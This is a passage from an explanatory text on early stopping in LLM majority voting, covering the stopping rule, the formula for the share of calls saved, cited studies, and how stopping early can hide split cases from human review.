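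Loo also suggests that extra samples can lower accuracy, because the smaller model's mathematics score fell slightly beyond 15 samples. The evidence is thin, since the smaller model answered only 250 questions. In addition, a model read the samples and chose the answer, instead of a program counting votes. That step may have caused the drop, because accuracy also fell at 16 samples in earlier work that let a model choose.

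When a vote is worth having, early stopping makes it cheaper without changing any answer. A system that plans $B$ calls can stop after $N$ of them once

$$v_1 > v_2 + (B - N)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up. With nine planned calls and a count of 5 to 1 after six, the three remaining votes can bring the runner-up only to 4, so the result is final. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, used this rule on a vote among nine different models and called the ones that had agreed most often with past verdicts first. They needed 5.84 calls on average, 35% fewer, with the same accuracy.

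The share of calls saved depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the leader's share of answers exceeds the runner-up's by $m$, its lead after $N$ calls is about $mN$. The vote is final when that lead equals the $B - N$ calls left, at $N = B/(1+m)$, so the share of calls saved is about $m/(1+m)$. For the kettle message, this would be 39% with the lettered form, where the shares are 0.80 and 0.15, but only 5% with the reworded form, where they are 0.50 and 0.45. Li and Li prove this formula for large budgets, and also prove that a rule that must always return the full vote's answer can save at most half of the calls. With 16 planned calls, the stopping rule saved them 28% to 30%.

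Saving more calls means accepting that some answers will change. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) stops when one answer is likely enough according to a statistical estimate. This cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 points. Both kinds of stopping rule need complete, separate answers. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a shortcut that repeatedly interrupts a single chain of reasoning to ask for its current answer, and stops when three in a row match. Three matching answers appeared in 679 of 684 chains, half of them within the first tenth of the reasoning, where they were least reliable.

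Stopping early uses fewer calls but takes longer, because the calls have to run one after another or in small batches instead of all at once.

Stopping a vote early can hide split cases from a team that sends them to a person. With five views, the vote is final at 3 to 0, so stopping there would cut the shop's calls for its 200 messages from 1,000 to at most 700 without changing any labels. But if the views run in random order, about 11 of the 50 split messages would reach 3 to 0 before the first dissenting vote and look unanimous. The shop should instead stop at the first disagreement, because the message is going to a person anyway, and otherwise run all five views.
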